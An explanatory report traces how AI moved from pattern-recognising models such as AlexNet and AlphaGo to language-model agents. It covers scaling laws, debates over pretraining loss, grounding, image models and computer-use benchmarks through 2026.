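# From pattern recognition to AI agents that plan, explore and use tools: how the shift happened and how far it generalises

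## What separates a model that recognises patterns from a system that acts?

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until a task ends. Much of the artificial intelligence that became well known in the 2010s was simpler and took one input, such as a photograph, and returned one output, such as the name of the object in it. Between about 2018 and 2026, researchers and AI companies came to build agents around language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word, part of a word or image patch that the model processes as one unit). By late 2026 such agents could write, run and correct software for hours without help. It is less clear how far their skill extends beyond the kinds of task developers trained them on, because a system can work alone for a long time and still be good at only one kind of task.

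### One bug report, three systems

Suppose that a user of an accounting program sends its makers a one-line report: the program crashes whenever she imports an empty file.

A classifier turns the report into a label, perhaps "crash, import, urgent", but somebody still has to fix the import. Developers build it by collecting old reports that staff have already sorted and adjusting a neural network until its labels match theirs. This is supervised learning, meaning training on inputs paired with correct answers that people supply. In a landmark example, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network, now known as AlexNet, with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. A version of it won that year's ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from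 its top five for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

A language model that answers in one reply gets closer to a fix. Most of its training is self-supervised, meaning that the model predicts the next token of a text and the text itself supplies the right answer, so no labels are needed. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this one objective turns web pages, books, code and dialogues into training material. Developers then usually add supervised training on prompts paired with good answers, which *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) lists among the standard steps. Given the bug report, such a model might propose a patch that checks for an empty file before the program reads the first line. The patch may well be right, but the model had no access to the program's files and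 no way to run the patch. If the patch calls a function that the program lacks, the mistake stays hidden until the user tries it.

The agent may contain the same language model, surrounded by software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to it. The agent lists the project's files, opens the import code, writes a test that reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs all the tests. Two other tests now fail, and their error messages go back to the model as new input. The model revises the patch, and the cycle continues until the tests pass or a limit on time or cost stops it.

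The terms for describing such a system come from reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training by trial that makes rewarded actions more likely. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from, here the files and the terminal. The policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action, here the language model. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every command and response in order. An agent needs a policy and an environment to run, but needs a reward only in training.

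*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the environment from the task. An environment is a triple $\langle S, A, P \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of available actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and a point at which the attempt ends. One environment can therefore have many tasks. For example, the accounting program's code stays the same whether the goal is to stop the crash, speed up the import or write the manual.

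The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, to help fix a display glitch in the Safari browser. According to Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the agent built its own screenshot mechanism and a small local server to log what the browser was doing, and used both to fix the bug. This is one user's anecdote, but it shows that an agent can collect missing evidence, which a model limited to a single reply cannot do. Putting a model in a loop was not enough to make this work reliably. In the earlier agents that Zhang and colleagues survey, one malformed command or unnoticed error could derail the whole run.

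### AlphaGo planned and acted in 2016

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was planning and acting before the first of today's large language models existed. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how. This history does not fit a common summary of these years, that AI first learned to recognise patterns and later learned to plan and act.

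Its training began with imitation. The team took 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and trained a policy network to predict the human player's next move. On positions held back from training it was right 57.0% of the time, where the best earlier system managed 44.4%. The network then played against older versions of itself, with a reward of zero until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Write $p(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $\theta$ for its parameters. The two training rules are almost the same:

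$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} \qquad \text{reinforcement: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, z$$

Imitation learning makes every move that a human played more likely. In reinforcement learning, the network plays its own moves, and the result of the game, $z$, determines whether they become more or less likely. A good move in a lost game becomes less likely along with the blunders, and these errors average out only over very many games. After reinforcement learning, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation.

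AlphaGo planned during play. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, far too many possible sequences to check them all, so AlphaGo explored only some. It favoured moves that had scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network rated highly and the search had seldom tried. It evaluated the positions it reached with a second network that estimated the winner and with a fast simulated game to the end, and the best version weighted the two results equally. It then played the move it had explored most. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

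AlphaGo could only play Go, since its input was a 19 × 19 board and its output a choice among legal Go moves. Its search also relied on exact rules, which few tasks have, to compute the position after any sequence of moves without playing them. An agent that repairs accounting software usually has to make an edit and run the tests to find out what the edit does, and it works from only the files it has opened.

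Early large language models, by contrast, were broad but did not act. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters, and similar models went on to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. They were passive in the sense that Plaat and colleagues use, producing output only in response to a specific input and doing nothing with the result. Over the following years, developers combined the two lines of work. They kept the breadth of the language model, gave it an environment to act in, and went on to train it by reward on whole trajectories, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on whole games.

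### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy and generality are separate quantities. Autonomy is how long and how independently a system works towards a goal without human help. Generality is the range of tasks it performs well. "Levels of AGI", a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, also separates the two (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes autonomy in that framework as a separate dimension that does not affect how general a system is considered to be.

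How general a system is depends on how well it must perform each task. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". GPT-3 looks very general if a passable attempt is enough, but hardly general at all if it must match a competent professional.

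| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | One task: sorting photographs into 1,000 classes | None: one image in, one set of labels out |
| AlphaGo (2016) | One game, at a level above the best humans | A whole game, about 150 turns counting both players |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Most tasks that fit in text, at uneven quality | One reply, after which a person decides what to do |
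| Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent (2026) | As broad as GPT-3 and far more skilled; best measured in software | Software tasks that take a human programmer roughly 12 hours |

The 12-hour figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. It rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human programmer needs for them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. These estimates don't measure how long the model itself runs. By late 2025 Anthropic was claiming that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on building a workplace chat app, a claim that 80,000 Hours'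 *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats. That figure is running time, so it can't be compared directly with METR's 12 hours. Both figures concern software, so a rise in either is evidence about autonomy but almost no evidence about generality.

Generality has no comparable measure. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that "Levels of AGI" grades AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and the general systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI", below the "Competent" grade, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. Models have improved a great deal in the two years since, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism of the scheme is less dated. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the framework allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general, and propose five levels based on how many tasks an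 agent masters and how varied those tasks are. A graded scale suits the present question because the dispute is over how much broader a 2026 agent is than AlphaGo, not whether it is broader.

### Three kinds of generalisation

Generalising means doing well on something that was not in the training data. Some kinds of generalisation are much harder than others, and AlphaGo illustrates three kinds.

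A system can generalise to new examples of the same task. Silver and colleagues first used complete human games to train the network that estimates the winner, and it memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the gap nearly closed, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. For the bug-fixing agent, the equivalent is fixing another crash of the same kind in a program it has never seen.

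A further step is to handle harder versions of the same task. When AlphaGo gave three strong programs four free moves at the start of each game, its win rate fell by an amount that depended on the opponent, but it still won 77%, 86% and 99% of its games against them. In debugging, a harder version might involve twenty files and a fault that shows up only once a week.

AlphaGo could not generalise to other domains at all, since its network could not even take in a chess position. DeepMind later used a similar method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a fresh network for each game, so the learned skill did not carry over. For the coding agent, the question is whether training on software improves its work on something like a contract dispute, where there are no tests to run.

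Luo and colleagues note a growing literature in which RL agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark fail badly after minor changes to their environment that a person would hardly count as a new task. For an agent, what counts as "the same task" depends on what happened to vary in its training data.

### Turning points, 2012 to 2026

- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest and makes supervised training of large neural networks the standard way to recognise images.
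- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, using imitation, reinforcement learning and search together.
- June 2018: OpenAI releases GPT-1, with 117 million parameters. It learns first from unlabelled text and then adapts to each task with a little supervised training.
- 2020: GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes on new tasks from a few examples in the prompt.
- November 2022: OpenAI puts a chat interface on GPT-3.5 and calls it ChatGPT.
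- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, its first reasoning model, meaning one that it trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. METR's estimate for o1 is 40 minutes of human work.
- February 2025: Anthropic introduces Claude Code, a coding agent. In November of that year it releases Claude Opus 4.5, the first model with which Willison found that the agent's default result was generally right.
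- June 2026: Claude Fable 5 appears, the first of a class of models that, in Willison's description, can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines the goal and provides the tools.
- November 2026: METR publishes Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, yet METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that the models designed to be useful.

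These steps overlapped. DeepMind was training networks by reward two years before GPT-1. Anthropic had offered its agent software, Claude Code, for nine months before Willison thought a model was good enough to make it a daily tool. AI companies kept releasing models that answer in a single pass after reasoning models had arrived, and Zhang and colleagues name GPT-4.5 as one of them. Work on specialised RL also continued. Drawing on more than 2,000 publications, Luo and colleagues conclude that the field has split into a branch dominated by large language models and another that still pursues generalisation within particular domains.

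## What did training on text prediction make possible?

The language model in the bug-fixing agent could read an error message and write a plausible patch before anyone trained it to act. Most of that ability came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network trains only on predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Developers call the resulting network a base model, and they call any later training, by imitation or by reward, post-training.

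### How next-token training works

Developers split the text into tokens and cut it into sequences. From a sequence of 1,025 tokens, for example, the network receives the first 1,024 as input. Its targets are the last 1,024, so at each position it has to predict the next token. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, adjusts each parameter to make those tokens slightly more likely, and moves to the next batch. A large training run repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

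The quantity that the program pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation: look up the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. With $p_i$ for the probability given to the $i$-th correct token, and $N$ tokens in all,

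$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.386 and a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8.

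The logarithm in the loss heavily penalises a model for giving a correct token a very low probability. If a model gives three correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each and a fourth only 0.01, its average probability is 0.38, but its loss is 1.67 and its perplexity 5.3. A model that gives all four 0.25 has a lower average but a better perplexity of 4. A single correct token with probability zero makes the loss infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use this to show that perplexity does not always reflect skill, since a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

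The loss can't reach zero either, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Formally,

$$L = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of the text, $Q$ is the model's, $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty for the difference between the two distributions. Training can shrink only the second term, and the size of the first is unknown.

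### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the loss followed simple power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When no other factor was limiting, loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$ for $N$ parameters, $D^{-0.095}$ for $D$ training tokens and $C^{-0.050}$ for computation $C$. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. That improvement is small by most standards, but it is predictable, so a company could estimate the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones.

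Kaplan's team also advised using most of any extra computation to enlarge the network. Under their formula, a network trained with ten times the computation should be about 5.4 times larger but get only about 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines, training its 175 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that the big models of the time had therefore been trained on far too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about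 a fifth of the text. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged about 67% and Gopher 60%.

Both papers predict a model's loss, but neither gives a rule for which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss. GPT-3 had already shown how much about a model's abilities this leaves unpredicted.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 by writing a few solved examples of a task into the prompt, adding a new case and letting the model continue the text. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could gain from the examples only while reading them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

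The arithmetic results are more revealing, since OpenAI hadn't set out to teach the model arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% with four digits and 9.3% with five. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers. Still, the sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers shows that it had only partly learned addition.

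Prediction rewards this kind of learning because documents are full of repeated patterns. A page may contain a glossary, a table or an exercise sheet, and a model that picks up the pattern in the first few lines will predict the remaining lines better. GPT-3 was uneven at it, though, and did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

### General skill or surface regularity?

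The argument that learning to predict text builds general skill is that the hardest tokens can't be predicted well without understanding the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the next word well, a reader has to have followed the plot. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the argument more generally in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by treating a language model as a compressor. Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in about −log₂ $p$ bits, so a token with probability 0.25 takes 2 bits, and better prediction means a smaller file. Once a model has captured spelling and grammar, the regularities left to learn are in facts, arithmetic and what people are trying to do.

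Even if perfect prediction would require understanding, it doesn't follow that a given model understands. Loss is averaged over all tokens, and only a small share of them depend on a plot or a proof, so a network could lower its loss for a long time by learning shallow statistics about which words go together. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) took this view, arguing that a language model stitches together linguistic forms without reference to meaning.

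In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it the board or the rules. The trained network proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries. The team could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So prediction can produce a model of what the text describes, at least in a small, closed world with millions of games to learn from.

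McCoy, Yao and colleagues found the opposite kind of result in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages whose answers were common word sequences and only 13% of those whose answers were improbable. It had real skill at the cipher, but its accuracy depended on how likely the answer was as text, so such a skill may not carry over fully to unfamiliar material.

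A separate weakness appears only over many steps. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes pretraining as imitation learning and recounts an experiment by Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. Ross recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a network to press the buttons he would have pressed. Because he drove well, nearly all the recordings showed the car in the middle of the road. Whenever the network drifted a little, it met situations the recordings hardly covered, made a larger error and eventually left the track.

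Something similar may explain why BabyAGI and AutoGPT struggled. These two projects of April 2023 called GPT-4 in a loop to carry out long tasks. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of steps, but it would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and grow more confused. Most people had stopped using the tools by the end of that year. Understanding AI's comparison with the racing game suggests that text prediction had given GPT-4 the separate skills but very little practice at recovering from its own errors. Nobody tested this interpretation on these tools, but it fits the evidence well.

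### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Arithmetic was one of their main examples. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters.

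Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it scores $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 59%, and most of the gain comes in the second half, which looks like a jump on a chart. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the curve became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

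This rules out the idea that something in the network switches on at a certain size, at least for the cases examined. It is less help in predicting what a model will do. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and a smooth curve helps a forecaster only if they knew in advance which curve to draw. Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty with OpenAI's own models. He credits GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-4 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and says it was "not at all clear a priori" that those abilities would appear at those levels of loss.

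### Did pretraining stall after GPT-4?

AI companies rarely publish their loss, so for years outsiders could only guess how much of each new model's gain came from better pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of losses for its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The losses, reported as log-perplexity (another name for the loss $L$ above), were measured on internal OpenAI code kept out of training. Pachocki's post gives only some of the values as numbers. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, added a value for a Microsoft model that his team ran on the same data with OpenAI's permission.

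| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

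The last two columns are converted from the loss $L$, and the "typical" probability is the geometric mean, $e^{-L}$. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The slower rate amounts to a fall of 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, about the same as the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

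Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's gains in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. His one exception is GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Other evidence supports this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the differences between them owe little to new pretraining. METR's task-length estimates also rose from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for GPT-5 during the flat stretch. However, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research for training, told Fortune (2025) that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pretraining. Both accounts could be true, because better pretraining methods may reduce the cost of training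 or running a model without lowering its loss. This is one reason to want the chart Raschka asks for, with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. The stall may also have been specific to OpenAI, since Fortune reports that Google's researchers credited improved pretraining, along with post-training, for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but OpenAI switched to another for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on the worry that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokeniser splits the same file into 900 tokens, a newer model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.01. The new vocabulary is about twice as large and probably yields fewer tokens, so an uncorrected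 switch would hide progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It could not by itself produce the steep fall that began in 2026. Suleyman suggests measuring loss in bits per byte of text instead, which doesn't depend on how the text is split.

The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written extensively about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible. Every model is tested on the same text, so some of the noise should cancel out, but a small sample of one company's code may be unrepresentative in ways that favour some models. Raschka mentions that labs still have to decide how much code to include in their training data. A lab that raised the share of code would probably improve its score on this test whether or not its model got better at anything else. Pachocki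 himself says that code prediction is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

If the 2026 acceleration is real, whether it lasts depends partly on its cause. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that most of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also called GPT-5.5 the product of a two-year effort. Such a catch-up would slow once OpenAI had used up that backlog of research. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and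 doesn't claim to have proved it, and 13 models are too few to settle the question.

The flat stretch also shows that loss leaves out much of what a model can do. As Pachocki acknowledges, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering greatly improves a model's abilities but doesn't change its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own falling loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model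 is accurate.

Pachocki's strongest evidence that loss still matters comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doesn't think it shows that loss still matters, because nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time, so a correlation was bound to appear. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If they are right, progress could continue even if pretraining stalled again.

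## What do images, screens and robots add?

GPT-3 learned only from text, so its only link between the word "apple" and an actual apple was other words. By November 2026 the leading models also accept images, operate computers from screenshots and control robot arms. These additions clearly widen what a model can do, but it is harder to tell whether they also change what it understands. Philosophers and linguists were arguing about that well before the models could process images.

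### The grounding argument

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty of learning what words mean from other words alone. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one string of characters to another without ever reaching the things they refer to. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of words to perception and building the rest from them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

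Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns of the messages well enough to impersonate one islander. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no experience of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

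Piantadosi and Hill dispute that meaning depends so heavily on reference. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text does record. Patel and Pavlick tested a related idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They described small grid worlds in text, showed GPT-3 what a few direction words referred to, and found that the largest version could often apply direction words missing from the examples. On this view, the model has already learned most of the relations between concepts from text and needs only a few examples to connect them to what they refer to.

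Training on images and training on text also seem to lead networks towards similar internal representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared language models with image models trained separately. The better the language model, the more closely its internal arrangement of items matched the image model's. The match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

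Bender and Koller's argument covers only training on form alone, and they accept that data tied to something outside language could teach meaning. A program's text sometimes contains such a tie, for example a line asserting that a function returns 9 for the input 3. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) that such assertions are enough to recover the meaning of a language in which every expression has the same value wherever it appears. When the value depends on context, the task can become uncomputable. An agent repairing the accounting program can also run the function and see the result, which gives it some contact with what its words are about, even without a camera.

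### How images enter a language model

Researchers first made pictures and sentences comparable on a large scale through contrastive training. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI used it for CLIP, which they described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. CLIP contains one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for a caption. Each training step takes $N$ pairs, compares every image with every caption, and adjusts both networks so that matching vectors move closer together and mismatched ones move apart. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned scale, the loss is

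$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The term with $s_{ij}$ in its denominator measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image, and the term with $s_{ji}$ measures how well it picks the right image for a caption. Both use the same cross-entropy as text models, except that the model chooses among the items in a batch instead of the tokens in a vocabulary. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so a model that gave every item equal probability would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

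CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions the user writes, one for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. It reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without training on any of the dataset's labelled examples. A conventional network trained on those examples matched CLIP's ImageNet score but fell to 25.2% on sketches of the same kinds of object, while CLIP scored 60.2%. Learning from varied captions had made CLIP much less dependent on how images look in one dataset.

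The objective also does little to teach a model who did what to whom, because the model can usually pick the right caption from a batch without knowing this. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) showed that models of this type often cannot tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse".

CLIP can match images with text but cannot generate text about them. To build a model that can, developers convert the image into a form that a language model can process alongside words. They cut the image into square patches (a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels) and turn each patch into a vector of the same size as the model uses for a text token. LLaVA, an open model released in 2023, first passes the image through CLIP's image network, then uses a small trained layer to convert the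 output into vectors for an existing language model.

A model built like this can inherit CLIP's blind spots. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but people can easily tell apart, such as a dog facing left and one facing right. They wrote a question about each difference and gave credit only when the answers for both images were correct. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4 with vision scored 38.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

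Other developers train one network on several media from the start. Google described its first Gemini models in 2023 as built this way. Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts image and text tokens the same way. This approach removes the separate matching objective that would otherwise determine which visual details are kept, though converting images to tokens still discards some.

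### Operating a computer from screenshots

Suppose the accounting program has no command line and can import files only through its menus. An agent that can read the screen can still import a file. The loop is the same as in a terminal, but the model receives a screenshot instead of a command's output and replies with a click at particular coordinates or text to type. The model therefore has to connect the words "Import file" to a position in pixels, which is a modest form of grounding.

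In October 2024, Anthropic gave a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ability to operate a computer from screenshots. The company said it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to other software surprisingly quickly. But the model was unreliable. It completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone on OSWorld, the main benchmark, which was the best result at the time.

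OSWorld, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, including spreadsheets, browsers, email and image editors. A script grades each attempt by checking the final state of the machine, for example whether a file holds the right values, rather than the clicks that led to it. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, while the best model in the original study completed 12.2%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

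Companies have since moved to harder versions, and the scoring rule now makes a large difference. Thezvi lists two scores for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, 89 with partial credit and 55 under strict scoring. The best earlier Claude model scored 87 and 53. If both scores come from the same runs, the attempts that did not fully succeed still earned about three quarters of the available credit, so most failures were near misses. A near miss can still be unusable, like an invoice that lacks its last field. The strict score is therefore the better guide to how much work a user can hand over, and the partial score to how close the next model may be to finishing these tasks.

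### Models that output movement

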